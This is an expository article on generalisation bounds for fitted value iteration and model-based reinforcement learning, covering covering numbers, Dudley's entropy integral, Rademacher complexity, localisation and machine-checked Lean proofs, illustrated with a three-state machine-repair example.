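# Generalisation guarantees for learned dynamics and value functions: covering numbers and Dudley's entropy integral in sequential decision-making

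## Learning a value function or a transition model from samples

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, where each choice brings some reward and changes the situation for the next choice. The agent, the program that makes the choices, usually starts without a description of its environment. Instead, it has samples, which are records of what happened after a certain action in a certain situation. From these it can fit a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation, or a transition model, which estimates what happens next.

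A generalisation guarantee for such a fit has the form "with n samples the error is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ". How large n must be depends partly on the richness of the family of functions the agent chooses from, which can be measured with covering numbers or Dudley's entropy integral. The difficulty peculiar to sequential decisions is that the agent feeds its fitted function, errors included, back into its own computation dozens or thousands of times.

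### The decision problem on three states

The literature usually models an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities P(s′|s, a) for the next state s′, which depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, so rewards much further away than the effective horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps count for little. Some papers drop the discount and use a fixed number of steps H instead.

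Take a machine that is good, worn or broken, with γ = 0.5:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | run | 1 | good or worn, probability ½ each |
| good | repair | 0 | good |
| worn | run | 0.5 | broken |
| worn | repair | 0 | good |
| broken | run | 0 | broken |
| broken | repair | 0 | worn |

A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value function V^π(s) is the expected total discounted reward from s onwards, and its action-value function Q^π(s, a) is the same total when the first action is a and later actions follow π. V* and Q* are the best achievable values. Here the best policy runs a good machine and repairs a worn or broken one, and V* is 1.6 for good, 0.8 for worn and 0.4 for broken. Running a worn machine has Q* = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, a little less than the 0.8 for repairing it. Since no reward exceeds Rmax = 1, no value can exceed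 Vmax = Rmax/(1−γ) = 2. With γ = 0.99, Vmax would be 100, and error bounds grow with Vmax.

The Bellman operator T turns one value function into another:

(TV)(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) ]

One application is a backup. V* is the only function that a backup leaves unchanged; for the good machine, 1 + 0.5 × (½ × 1.6 + ½ × 0.8) gives 1.6 again. T is also a γ-contraction. If two value functions differ by at most d in every state, their backups differ by at most γd, because averaging over next states cannot widen the largest gap, choosing the best action cannot either, and the discount then shrinks it. Value iteration, which is nothing more than repeated backups, therefore closes in on V* from any starting point:

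| Backups | good | worn | broken | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.375 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.469 | 0.688 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

For rewards between 0 and 1, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives a general bound of γ^k/(1−γ) on the error after k backups, which is 0.25 here for k = 3. To act on a value function V, the agent follows the greedy policy, which in each state takes the action that attains the maximum in the backup. If V is within ε of V* everywhere, the greedy policy's value is at most 2γε/(1−γ) below that of the best policy.

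### Replacing the exact backup by samples

An exact backup requires the transition probabilities and a table entry for every state. When the dynamics are unknown and the state space is very large, the agent has neither, so it chooses a class F of functions, such as linear functions of some features or neural networks of a given shape, and uses regression to generalise to states it has not seen.

*Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration* (Munos and Szepesvári, 2008) analyses a sampled form of fitted value iteration (FVI) that relies on a generative model, a simulator that returns a reward and a sampled next state for any state and action on request.

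1. Start from some V₀ in F.
2. Draw N base states from a distribution μ. For each of them and each action, ask the simulator for M rewards and next states.
3. At each base state, average reward + γV_k(next state) over the M draws, separately for each action. The largest average is the target.
4. Let V_{k+1} be the function in F that fits the N targets best.
5. After K rounds, act greedily with respect to V_K.

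Fitted Q-iteration (FQI) learns from rows (s, a, r, s′), each containing a state, an action, the reward and the next state, and does not need the simulator.

1. Set Q₀ to zero everywhere.
2. For each row compute the target y = r + γ · max over a′ of Q_k(s′, a′).
3. Regress y on (s, a) to get Q_{k+1}.
4. After K rounds, choose in each state the action with the largest Q_K.

Fitted Q iteration uses the same sampled state-action pairs as regression inputs in every iteration and recomputes only the targets. *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel, 2005) named the method, which Ernst and colleagues had described two years earlier.

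FQI needs only one next state per row because its maximum is inside the average. FVI takes the maximum of averages, which is biased upwards. Suppose two actions are both truly worth 0.5, and each estimate is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal probability. The larger estimate is then 0.55 on average. To shrink this bias, Munos and Szepesvári need M, the number of next states sampled per state-action pair, to grow, which makes their rate slower than that of ordinary regression.

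The model-based alternative fits the environment first and thinks afterwards.

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from the data. In a small table, as in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the estimate of P(s′|s, a) is the fraction of draws from (s, a) that landed in s′.
2. Plan in the estimated MDP, by value iteration for instance, as though it were the true one.

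Certainty equivalence means planning with the estimated model as though it were exact. If ten trial runs of the good machine end in good six times and in worn four times, planning with 0.6 and 0.4 gives the good state a value of 1.667 instead of 1.6. The resulting policy is still the best one despite this error. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, uses certainty equivalence as its baseline for every reinforcement-learning problem and finds it typically quite competitive. The support is firmer for finite tables. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, report that model-based methods reach the best possible sample size whether the data come from a simulator, the agent's own interaction or a fixed log. Standard versions of Q-learning, which updates its estimates one transition at a time without a model, fall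 short in some regimes. These results assume a finite table and no function class, so they may not carry over to large state spaces, where the model must also come from some F.

### How this differs from ordinary regression

In ordinary regression, the learner has n pairs (X, Y), drawn independently from one distribution, and must find a function that predicts Y from X. The generalisation error of a function is the gap between its average loss on the sample and its expected loss on a fresh pair from the same distribution. For a single function and a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds this gap by √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 pairs and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.043. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, call this inequality the foundation of everything in supervised learning. It is harder to apply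 to sequential decisions, for several reasons.

The regression target depends partly on the agent's own earlier fit. Suppose the first round of FQI gives the broken machine a value of 0.4 instead of 0. In the next round, every target for running a worn machine is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 instead of 0.5. Every row shares this error, so averaging a million rows still gives 0.7. *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) traces the known instability of FQI to this moving target. The iterates can diverge even with infinite data and exact linear regression. Planning in a learned model has a similar problem, because every backup uses the same flawed transition probabilities.

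The samples may also not be independent, as Hoeffding's inequality requires. A log of operations is often one long trajectory in which each state depends on the last. Suppose someone runs a new machine for a thousand steps and never repairs it. On average, two of the thousand rows concern the good state and one the worn state; the other 997 record a broken machine staying broken. Jiang and Xie, like much of the theory, treat the rows as independent and say that this is a simplification. When the agent gathers its own data, its estimates also affect which data it sees. An agent that wrongly comes to believe that running a worn machine is better than repairing it stops collecting rows about the repair.

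The loss that matters also changes, from Q_K's error on the log to the reward its greedy policy fails to collect. If Q_K fits the run-to-failure log exactly except for running a worn machine, where it gives 1.2 instead of 0.7, the root-mean-square error on the log is only 0.016, because that pair makes up about one row in a thousand. But the greedy policy now runs the worn machine, and an owner who starts with a worn one gets 0.667 instead of 0.8, a loss more than eight times the error on the log. Munos and Szepesvári therefore distinguish the distribution μ, from which the data come, from the distribution ρ, which weights the states where performance matters. The two are linked by a concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio of the probability that some policy reaches a state to the probability of that state in the data. Jiang and Xie add that the data must cover the policy the agent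 ends up with, which is awkward because that policy is itself random and nobody controls it directly.

### Where the loss of the final policy comes from

In any one round the fitted function misses the exact backup for two reasons. Write ΠTV_k for the member of F closest to TV_k, the function that regression would return with unlimited data. Then

V_{k+1} − TV_k = (V_{k+1} − ΠTV_k) + (ΠTV_k − TV_k)

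The first bracket is estimation error, caused by the finite sample, and the second is approximation error, caused by the limits of F. Some analyses combine the two, but *Heuristics for Combinatorial Optimization via Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates them by measuring each fit against ΠTV_k. Stopping after K rounds adds a further error, which even exact value iteration has.

All of these show up in an explicit bound for FQI in *Towards Surrogate Based Dequantization of Quantum Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose setting is the replacement of quantum models by classical ones. Averaged over states and actions, the loss of the final policy is at most

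2φγ/(1−γ)² · (ε_est + β) + 4γ^{K+1}/(1−γ)² · Rmax

where ε_est is the estimation error, β the approximation error and φ a factor for the mismatch between the data and the places that policies visit. The multiplier is harsh. At γ = 0.9 it equals 180φ, so an error of 0.01 per round can cost 1.8φ on a scale where the largest possible value is 10.

The stopping term is the easiest to shrink. Ernst and colleagues bound the loss from N rounds of exact value iteration by 2γ^N·Rmax/(1−γ)². With Rmax = 1, the machine with γ = 0.5 needs 10 rounds to bring this bound below 0.01, and a problem with γ = 0.99 needs 1,444. Extra rounds of FQI require more computation but no new data, while the version of FVI that draws fresh samples every round needs more of both.

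More data cannot remove approximation error. Suppose F contains only functions that give worn and broken machines the same value. Then F cannot represent the first exact backup, (1, 0.5, 0), and least squares with equal weights returns (1, 0.25, 0.25). Every later round may add new approximation error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a case from a standard growth model in which FQI stalls at an error of 1.65 because its features cannot represent the action-value function, while FVI reaches an error of 0.001.

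To measure this error over many rounds, the survey uses the smallest value of ‖Tf − f‖ over the class F, which is zero whenever F contains the optimal function. Munos and Szepesvári use the inherent Bellman error, the largest distance from F to the backup of any of its members. Their measure is the reliable one, because fitted iteration can diverge even when F contains the optimal function and the survey's measure is therefore zero.

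Enlarging F tends to help with approximation, although a richer class also has more backups to represent. It makes estimation harder.

### Fixed functions and chosen functions

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a function chosen before seeing the data, but regression returns the function that fits the data best. For example, suppose ten labels are fair coin flips and 1,024 predictors each guess them independently at random. A predictor picked in advance gets all ten right with probability 1/1,024. The best of the 1,024 does so with probability about 0.63, although its true error rate is still one half. The inequality holds for each predictor fixed in advance, but it doesn't apply to the best one, because which predictor is best depends on the labels.

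The standard remedy is to bound the largest gap over the whole class F, which also bounds the gap of whatever function the regression returns. For a finite class, this loosens the bound only modestly. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each function with failure probability δ/|F| makes it hold for all of them at once with probability at least 1 − δ, and replaces log(2/δ) with log(2|F|/δ). With a thousand pairs, a million functions and δ = 0.05, the bound rises from 0.043 to 0.094.

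The same problem arises again within each round of fitted iteration. The bound on V_{k+1} assumes that V_k, which supplies the targets, was fixed before the samples were drawn. This holds if every round draws fresh samples, but that takes K times as much data. FQI reuses its samples, so Q_k already depends on the noise in the samples used to fit Q_{k+1}. Munos and Szepesvári handle the version of FVI that reuses samples by making the bound hold for every pair of functions in F, with f as the fit and g as the source of the targets, which requires controlling all the differences f − Tg. An agent that plans in a learned model faces a similar dependence, because its value function is computed from the same samples as the estimated probabilities.

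Counting the members of F works only when F is finite. Even the class of linear functions with one real coefficient is infinite, which makes log|F| useless. But many of these functions are nearly identical, so we instead use the covering number, the smallest number of functions needed for every member of F to lie within ε of one of them.

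## Covering numbers, Dudley's integral and Rademacher complexity, 1959–2005

Covering numbers predate learning theory. Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov (1959) used them in *ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces* to compare the sizes of infinite sets of functions. The logarithm of a covering number is the set's metric entropy. Kolmogorov and Vitushkin used entropy to prove that some functions of n variables cannot be represented by functions of fewer variables when all the functions must satisfy certain smoothness conditions, as Clements (1963) recounts in *Entropies of Several Sets of Real Valued Functions*. In learning theory, entropy replaces log|F| when the function class F is infinite.

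### One cover for the whole class

Extending Hoeffding's inequality to every member of a finite class at once relies on the union bound: the probability of at least one of several failures is at most the sum of their probabilities. For functions with values between −Vmax and Vmax the result is, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ Vmax · √(2 log(2|F|/δ) / n)

where the gap is the distance between a function's average on the n samples and its true mean. If F is infinite, take a smallest cover, of size N(ε), with the distance between two functions measured by their largest difference at any point. Replacing f by its neighbour in the cover changes the sample average by at most ε and the true mean by at most ε, so for every f in F

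gap ≤ 2ε + Vmax · √(2 log(2N(ε)/δ) / n)

For example, the functions θx, with x and θ between 0 and 1, take values in an interval of length 1, so Vmax is ½ after a shift. The ten slopes 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95 cover the class at ε = 0.05, and with 1,000 samples and δ = 0.05 the bound is 0.155. A cover of 500 slopes at ε = 0.001 lowers the bound to 0.072, compared with 0.043 for a single fixed function. The extra slopes add little to the bound because it depends on the size of the cover only through a logarithm.

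For a class with d parameters, comparing volumes bounds the covering number. Take a largest possible set of points in a d-dimensional ball of radius R that are all more than ε apart. These points form a cover, since any uncovered point could be added to the set. The balls of radius ε/2 around them do not overlap and fit inside a ball of radius R + ε/2, so by volume there are at most (1 + 2R/ε)^d of them. The entropy is therefore about d log(1/ε), and with ε = Vmax/√n the bound becomes a constant times Vmax√(d log n / n).

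Smoothness alone gives a much larger class, such as all functions on the d-dimensional unit cube that change by at most L·t when no coordinate moves by more than t, where L is the Lipschitz constant. To approximate such a function, one can cut the cube into cells of side ε/L and round the value at each cell's centre to a multiple of ε. The resulting step function is within ε of the original. Between neighbouring cells the rounded value rises one step, falls one step or stays the same, so there are at most about 3 to the power (L/ε)^d step functions for each starting value. The entropy therefore grows like (L/ε)^d, a power of 1/ε, whereas the entropy of the d-parameter class grows only logarithmically in 1/ε. Clements uses much the same method to count functions on an interval when only their second differences are bounded, in which case two neighbouring rounded values leave at most seven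 possibilities for the third.

Extra smoothness lowers the exponent. For the class of functions whose k-th derivatives change by at most a constant times t^a over a distance t, Kolmogorov found that the entropy grows like (1/ε)^(d/q), where q = k + a. Clements proved that the order of growth stays the same when the distance between two functions is their average gap over the cube instead of their largest gap.

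### Covers on the sample points

Some simple classes have no finite cover of this kind. Let f_t(x) be 1 if x ≥ t and 0 otherwise. Any two of these step functions differ by 1 somewhere, so no finite set of functions has a member within 0.4 of each of them. But on any n data points, the step functions produce at most n + 1 different patterns of values.

Pollard's inequality of 1984 uses this. It measures the distance between two functions by their average gap on the sample points. Munos and Szepesvári, who apply it to each round of fitted value iteration, quote it for functions with values between 0 and K:

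P(largest gap over F > ε) ≤ 8 · E[N(ε/8, F on the sample)] · exp(−nε² / (128K²))

For the step functions with ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, Pollard's inequality requires about 223,000 samples. Hoeffding's inequality requires 185 for one fixed function, and the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality requires the same number for all step functions at once, though it applies only to this class. Pollard's constants overstate the number of samples needed here by a factor of about 1,200, but his inequality is valuable because it works for any class with small covers on the sample.

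Haussler's bound of 1995 supplies such covers. The pseudo-dimension of a class is the largest number m for which there are m points, each with a threshold, such that the functions can lie above and below the thresholds in all 2^m patterns. For linear functions of d features it is at most d + 1. If the pseudo-dimension is V and the values lie between 0 and K, then on any sample of any size

N(ε, F on the sample) ≤ e(V + 1) · (2eK/ε)^V

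With ten features (V = 11), K = 1 and ε = 0.1, the two results together require about 965,000 samples. This number depends on the range K through a factor of K² and through K inside the logarithm. At γ = 0.99, where Vmax is 100, the same absolute error requires more than 10,000 times as many samples.

Covers of two function classes F₁ and F₂ can also be combined. If a function g changes by at most G times the total change in its two inputs, then the functions g(f₁, f₂), with f₁ from F₁ and f₂ from F₂, have an ε-cover of size N(ε/(2G), F₁) · N(ε/(2G), F₂). The entropy of the combined class is therefore at most the sum of the two classes' entropies at scale ε/(2G), which matters whenever a regression target contains a second function from the class.

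### Rademacher complexity and symmetrisation

A different way to measure richness is to ask how well a class can match pure noise. Draw n independent signs σ₁, ..., σₙ, each +1 or −1 with probability ½. The Rademacher complexity of F on the sample is

R(F) = E[ sup over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

The Rademacher complexity of a single function is zero, because its correlation with random signs averages to zero, while a class that contains every pattern of ±1 values on the sample has complexity 1.

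Symmetrisation connects this to the gap between sample average and true mean:

1. Imagine a second sample x′₁, ..., x′ₙ. The true mean of f is its expected average on that sample, so the expected largest gap between average and mean is at most the expected largest gap between the two averages.
2. The points xᵢ and x′ᵢ have the same distribution and are independent of all other pairs. Swapping them changes no probability but flips the sign of f(xᵢ) − f(x′ᵢ), so we may multiply each difference by a random sign.
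3. Split the signed sum into its two halves. Each half contributes one Rademacher complexity.

The expected largest gap is therefore at most 2R(F), where R(F) now includes an average over samples. To bound gaps in both directions, R(F) must take the absolute value of the signed sum, or F must contain −f with every f. Changing one sample point moves the largest gap by at most 2Vmax/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to quantities with this property, then adds Vmax√(2 log(1/δ)/n), a term that does not depend on the class, for a guarantee with probability 1 − δ. The swap in step 2 needs independent pairs, so data from a single trajectory need further tools.

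For a finite class there is Massart's lemma. Write ‖f‖ for the root-mean-square value of f on the sample. If a set has m functions, each with ‖f‖ ≤ r, then

R ≤ r · √(2 log m / n)

For any λ > 0, exp(λR) is at most the sum, over the m functions, of the expected exponential of λ times each function's signed average. Each term is at most exp(λ²r²/(2n)), and minimising the resulting bound on R over λ gives the lemma. The bound shrinks as r, the size of the functions in the set, gets smaller, whatever the range of the original class.

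### Dudley's bound by chaining

A single cover has to be fine because its error ε enters the bound directly, and the log N(ε) term is then scaled by the functions' full range. Chaining avoids this by approximating each function through a series of ever finer covers, so that each log covering number is scaled only by the small step between successive covers. Dudley (1967), in *The sizes of compact subsets of Hilbert space*, introduced the resulting integral to study Gaussian processes, which are families of jointly normal random variables. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Kolmogorov's chaining method. Dudley's entropy integral* attributes the chaining method to Kolmogorov.

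The proof for Rademacher complexity takes five steps.

1. Let D be the largest ‖f‖ in F, and set the scales α₀ = D, α₁ = D/2, α₂ = D/4 and so on. At scale α₀ the zero function alone covers F. At each later scale choose a smallest cover T_j, and let π_j(f) be the member of T_j nearest to f.
2. Write f as a chain that stops at level m: f = [f − π_m(f)] + Σ [π_j(f) − π_{j−1}(f)], with j running from 1 to m.
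3. The first bracket has norm at most α_m, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it correlates with the signs by at most α_m.
4. The link π_j(f) − π_{j−1}(f) has norm at most α_j + α_{j−1} = 3α_j, since both ends are close to f. There are at most N(α_j)² different links at level j. Massart's lemma therefore bounds their contribution by 3α_j · √(4 log N(α_j)/n) = 6α_j · √(log N(α_j)/n).
5. Since α_j = 2(α_j − α_{j+1}), each contribution is 12/√n times the area of a rectangle of width α_j − α_{j+1} and height √(log N(α_j)). The covering number only grows as the scale shrinks, so the rectangle fits under the curve √(log N(u)).

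Stopping the chain at a suitable level gives, for any α below D/2,

R(F) ≤ 4α + (12/√n) · ∫ from α to D/2 of √(log N(u)) du

*Note on Refined Dudley Integral Covering Number Bound* develops this cut-off form, which is necessary when the integral diverges at zero. The MIT lecture proves a high-probability version by applying the union bound to the links, with failure probabilities that sum to less than e^(−u), where u is a free confidence parameter.

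For linear functions of d features with ‖f‖ ≤ Vmax, the entropy is at most d log(3Vmax/u). The table gives each link's contribution in units of Vmax√(d/n), and the size of each cover when d = 10.

| Level j | Scale | Cover size, d = 10 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vmax/2 | 60 million | 4.0 |
| 2 | Vmax/4 | 62 billion | 2.4 |
| 3 | Vmax/8 | 63 trillion | 1.3 |
| 4 | Vmax/16 | 6.5 × 10¹⁶ | 0.7 |
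| 5 | Vmax/32 | 6.6 × 10¹⁹ | 0.4 |
| 6 and beyond | | | 0.5 |

At each level the covers grow a thousandfold but the contributions shrink by almost half, and the contributions sum to 9.3. Chaining thus gives 9.3·Vmax√(d/n), without the logarithm of n that appears with a single cover.

For parametric classes, removing the logarithm by chaining changes the form of the theorem but hardly affects sample-size calculations. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, the chained bound is 0.29·Vmax, while a single cover with Massart's lemma gives 0.12·Vmax. A direct calculation for this class, which projects the signs onto a d-dimensional space, gives 0.032·Vmax. With these constants, the chained bound is smaller than the single-cover bound only beyond about 10³⁴ samples per parameter.

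Bounding Dudley's integral loosely can bring back a logarithm of n. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), which studies fine-tuning large models through matrices of low rank r, uses the integral to bound the Rademacher complexity but replaces the integrand with its largest value, at the cut-off. The resulting bound contains √(rd log n / n), with further factors inside the logarithm, and is multiplied by a range bound that includes a Lipschitz constant. Integrating the same entropy bound exactly would have left a logarithm of r instead of one of n.

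### Rates when the entropy is a power

Chaining matters more for the larger classes. Suppose log N(u) grows like u^(−p). A single cover balances ε against √(ε^(−p)/n), which gives n^(−1/(2+p)). In Dudley's bound the integrand is u^(−p/2), and the rate depends on whether its integral is finite near zero.

| Entropy exponent | Single cover | Chained |
|---|---|---|
| p < 2 | n^(−1/(2+p)) | n^(−1/2) |
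| p = 2 | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/2) · log n |
| p > 2 | n^(−1/(2+p)) | n^(−1/p) |

For p below 2 the integral converges and the coarse scales dominate. At p = 2 every scale contributes equally, which produces the logarithm. For p above 2 the fine scales dominate, and the cut-off α has to be set at n^(−1/p) to balance them. For Lipschitz functions on an interval, where p = 1, take L = Vmax = 1 and an entropy of exactly 1/u. The chained bound is then 17/√n and the single-cover bound is 2.4·n^(−1/3), so the chained bound is smaller from about 130,000 samples.

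Classes of finite pseudo-dimension V can be grouped with parametric classes. Haussler's bound applies to covers measured by the average gap between functions, while Dudley's integral uses the root-mean-square gap. For functions between 0 and 1, the squared gap is at most the gap, so a cover at scale ε² in the first distance is also a cover at scale ε in the second. Another MIT OpenCourseWare lecture shows that the entropy is then at most a constant times V log(2/ε), so the integral gives a bound of order √(V/n).

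Dudley's integral can also overestimate the expected maximum. Take independent standard normal variables g₁, g₂, ... and divide g_k by √(log(k+1)). The expected maximum is finite, yet the entropy at scale u grows like 1/u² and the integral diverges. A covering number gives every part of a set the same weight, even parts with only a few scattered points. Majorizing measures, a later refinement, weight the parts differently and close this gap. *Majorizing Measures, Sequential Complexities, and Online Learning* (2021) studies them together with versions of Rademacher complexity for sequential data.

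For Lipschitz functions on a d-dimensional cube, p equals d, so the uniform rate for d > 2 is L·n^(−1/d). With d = 10, n = 10,000 and L = Vmax = 1, this is 0.40 before constants. If the entropy is exactly u^(−10), Dudley's bound with its factors 4 and 12 is about 2.0, although the Rademacher complexity of this class cannot exceed 1. The single-cover bound has a worse rate but gives 0.77.

Better proofs could improve the constants but not the exponent. Given any 10,000 points in the ten-dimensional unit cube, let f(x) be the distance from x to the nearest of them, measured in the coordinate that differs most. This function has Lipschitz constant 1 and is zero on the whole sample. But the part of the cube within distance r of the sample has volume at most 10,000·(2r)^10, so the mean of f over the cube is at least 0.18. The gap between sample average and mean is therefore at least 0.18 for every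 possible sample. Reducing this lower bound to 0.1 takes 3.8 million samples, and halving it to 0.05 takes 1,024 times as many.

A class with q orders of smoothness has p = d/q, so in ten dimensions the rate returns to n^(−1/2) when q is above 5.

### From functions to squared losses

A guarantee for regression must control the losses (f(x) − y)² as well as the functions f. The contraction lemma turns a bound on the Rademacher complexity of the functions into one for the losses. If each φᵢ changes by at most ℓ times the change in its input, then replacing every f(xᵢ) by φᵢ(f(xᵢ)) multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most ℓ.

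The proof treats one sample point at a time. Fix every sign but the last, and let A(f) be the part of the sum that these signs determine. Averaging over the last sign gives half of

sup over f of [A(f) + φ(f(xₙ))] + sup over g of [A(g) − φ(g(xₙ))]

The two φ terms differ by at most ℓ|f(xₙ) − g(xₙ)|. Since f and g range over the same class, exchanging them turns a negative difference into a positive one, so the absolute value is unnecessary. This leaves the same expression with ℓ·f(xₙ) in place of φ(f(xₙ)). Repeating this for the other points proves the lemma.

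In fitted Q-iteration the target is r + γ · max Q_k, which is at most Rmax + γVmax = Vmax in absolute value. The difference f(x) − y is then at most 2Vmax, so the squared loss has slope at most 4Vmax and the Rademacher complexity of the loss class is at most 4Vmax·R(F). For a d-parameter class R(F) is of order Vmax·√(d/n), which gives a bound on the squared error of order Vmax²·√(d/n).

This rate is poor. It requires n on the order of d·Vmax⁴ for a root-mean-square error of 1 with Vmax = 100 and d = 10, which is a billion samples, ignoring constants. Ordinary linear regression needs far fewer.

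### Localisation and the critical radius

The waste comes from treating every member of F alike, including functions so far from the target that least squares will almost never select them. *Local Rademacher complexities* (Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson, 2005) measured complexity only within a given distance of the target.

Regression with normal noise shows the mechanism. Let y_i = f*(x_i) + σw_i, where f* is in F and the w_i are independent standard normal variables, and let f̂ be the least-squares fit. Since f̂ fits the data at least as well as f*, expanding the squares gives

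½‖f̂ − f*‖² ≤ (σ/n) Σ w_i (f̂ − f*)(x_i)

If δ = ‖f̂ − f*‖, the right side is typically at most σ·G(δ), where G(δ) is the expected largest correlation with noise among differences f − f* of norm at most δ. The left side grows like δ². If the class of differences is star-shaped, meaning that it contains every shrunken copy of its members, G grows at most in proportion to δ, so the inequality must fail once δ is large enough. The critical radius δ* is the smallest δ with G(δ)/δ ≤ δ/(2σ), where the noise and distance terms balance.

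For linear functions of d features, G(δ) is at most δ√(d/n), so δ*² is at most 4σ²d/n, a rate of 1/n instead of 1/√n. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, state and formally prove a general theorem that then bounds the squared error by 16δ*², except with probability exp(−nδ*²/(2σ²)). With σ = 1, d = 10 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.064 and the failure probability is about 2 in a billion. The true expected error of linear regression is σ²d/n = 0.001, so here too the constants make the bound 64 times larger.

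For larger classes, Dudley's integral bounds G(δ), with an upper limit proportional to δ instead of the full range. With entropy u^(−p) and p below 2, the integral is of order δ^(1−p/2). Setting δ² equal to δ^(1−p/2)/√n gives a squared error of n^(−2/(2+p)), which for p = 1 is n^(−2/3), compared with n^(−1/2) without localisation. For p above 2, the fine scales dominate the integral and localisation does not improve the rate. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives both cases in one formula, a critical radius of n^(−1/max(2+p, 2p)). Its square at p = 10 is n^(−1/10), the same rate as for the uniform gap. Least squares over one finite cover of the class, with a well-chosen ε, reaches n^(−2/(2+p)) at every p, which is faster when p is above 2.

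The next table collects how the range and the smoothness enter, with constants dropped, noise as large as Vmax and entropy (L/u)^p.

| Class | Gap for the functions | Squared error, whole class | Squared error, localised |
|---|---|---|---|
| d parameters | Vmax·√(d/n) | Vmax²·√(d/n) | Vmax²·d/n |
| p < 2 | Vmax^(1−p/2)·L^(p/2)/√n | Vmax^(2−p/2)·L^(p/2)/√n | (Vmax²·L^p/n)^(2/(2+p)) |
| p > 2 | L·n^(−1/p) | Vmax·L·n^(−1/p) | Vmax·L·n^(−1/p) |

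In the example with Vmax = 100 and d = 10, localisation reduces the number of samples required from a billion to 100,000. In the last row, the gap for the functions no longer depends on the range, because only the fine scales matter and L controls those.

For bounded losses without normal noise, the argument also uses the fact that the losses of f and f* differ by at most 4Vmax·|f − f*|. The variance of this difference therefore shrinks as f approaches f*, and so do its fluctuations. The complexity of the functions near f* then depends on the squared distance r through a sub-root function, which grows no faster than √r and therefore crosses the line r exactly once. *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines its critical radius by this crossing. The current textbook form, in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026), uses the star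 hull of the loss differences, which includes all their scaled-down copies. The guide also shows that the entropy integral of F itself is enough to determine the rate.

Localisation can make the error fall faster in reinforcement learning. *Finite Sample Analysis of Minimax Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Uehara, Imaizumi and colleagues, 2021) estimates the action-value function of one policy from data produced by another. Its estimators use a second function, the critic, to detect where a candidate function violates the Bellman equation. Without a penalty on the size of the critic, the error falls as n^(−1/4) for classes of finite VC dimension, the analogue of pseudo-dimension for sets. With the penalty, the critical radius governs the error, which falls as n^(−1/2). For functions with α orders of smoothness in d dimensions, the rate with the penalty is n^(−α/(2α+d)), which is the localised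 rate above with p = d/α.

### Machine-checked proofs

These proofs are short on paper and omit many details. Munos and Szepesvári note that the largest of uncountably many random quantities may not be measurable, which would leave Pollard's probability undefined, but they ignore the issue. A proof written in a proof assistant such as Lean has to deal with it, because the software checks every step.

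Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, formalised the chain from symmetrisation through McDiarmid's inequality to the high-probability bound. They also formalised Massart's lemma and the cut-off form of Dudley's integral, with constants 4 and 12 and upper limit D/2. They prove the bound first for countable classes, then for classes with a countable dense subset. The extension requires f(x), at each x, and the true mean of f to vary continuously with the parameters. They could not find the condition on the mean stated in the standard texts. For linear functions, they derive a bound of XW/√n when the weights and inputs have Euclidean norms at most W and X, and a bound of order √(log d / n) when the constraint is on the sum of absolute weights. Their Dudley theorem uses the one-sided complexity, without the absolute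 value, and they keep it separate from the version with the absolute value, a distinction textbooks often blur. They have not yet formalised the contraction lemma for Lipschitz losses.

Zhang and colleagues went on to formalise localisation. Their 30,000 lines of Lean include Dudley's theorem, with constant 12√2, for sub-Gaussian processes, whose increments have tails no heavier than those of a normal variable. They also include the volume bound for the Euclidean ball, the critical radius and the rate σ²r/n for linear regression with a design matrix of rank r. An AI agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.5, wrote most of the proofs with about 500 hours of human supervision. It proved roughly 15% of the statements alone, and another 15% needed a person to step in.

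The most instructive failures were three false statements that survived several rounds of the agent's own checks until people found the errors by constructing counterexamples. One used a rectangle as an upper bound for an integrand that was not monotone. Step 5 of the chaining proof uses the same kind of comparison, which is valid there only because the covering number never falls as the scale shrinks.

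*Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (2026) has since treated measurability separately, also in Lean. Surveys of this small field can miss parts of it. For example, *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (November 2026) listed three machine-checked developments on generalisation, including the one by Sonoda and colleagues, but omitted the much larger library by Zhang and colleagues.

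According to Sonoda and colleagues, Vajjha and co-workers verified the convergence of exact value iteration in the proof assistant Coq in 2021. Neither of the two Lean libraries connects generalisation bounds to value iteration. Their theorems concern a single regression with independent samples or independent noise, whereas in fitted iteration the targets of each regression are computed from the previous one.

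## How errors pass from one backup to the next, 1995–2010

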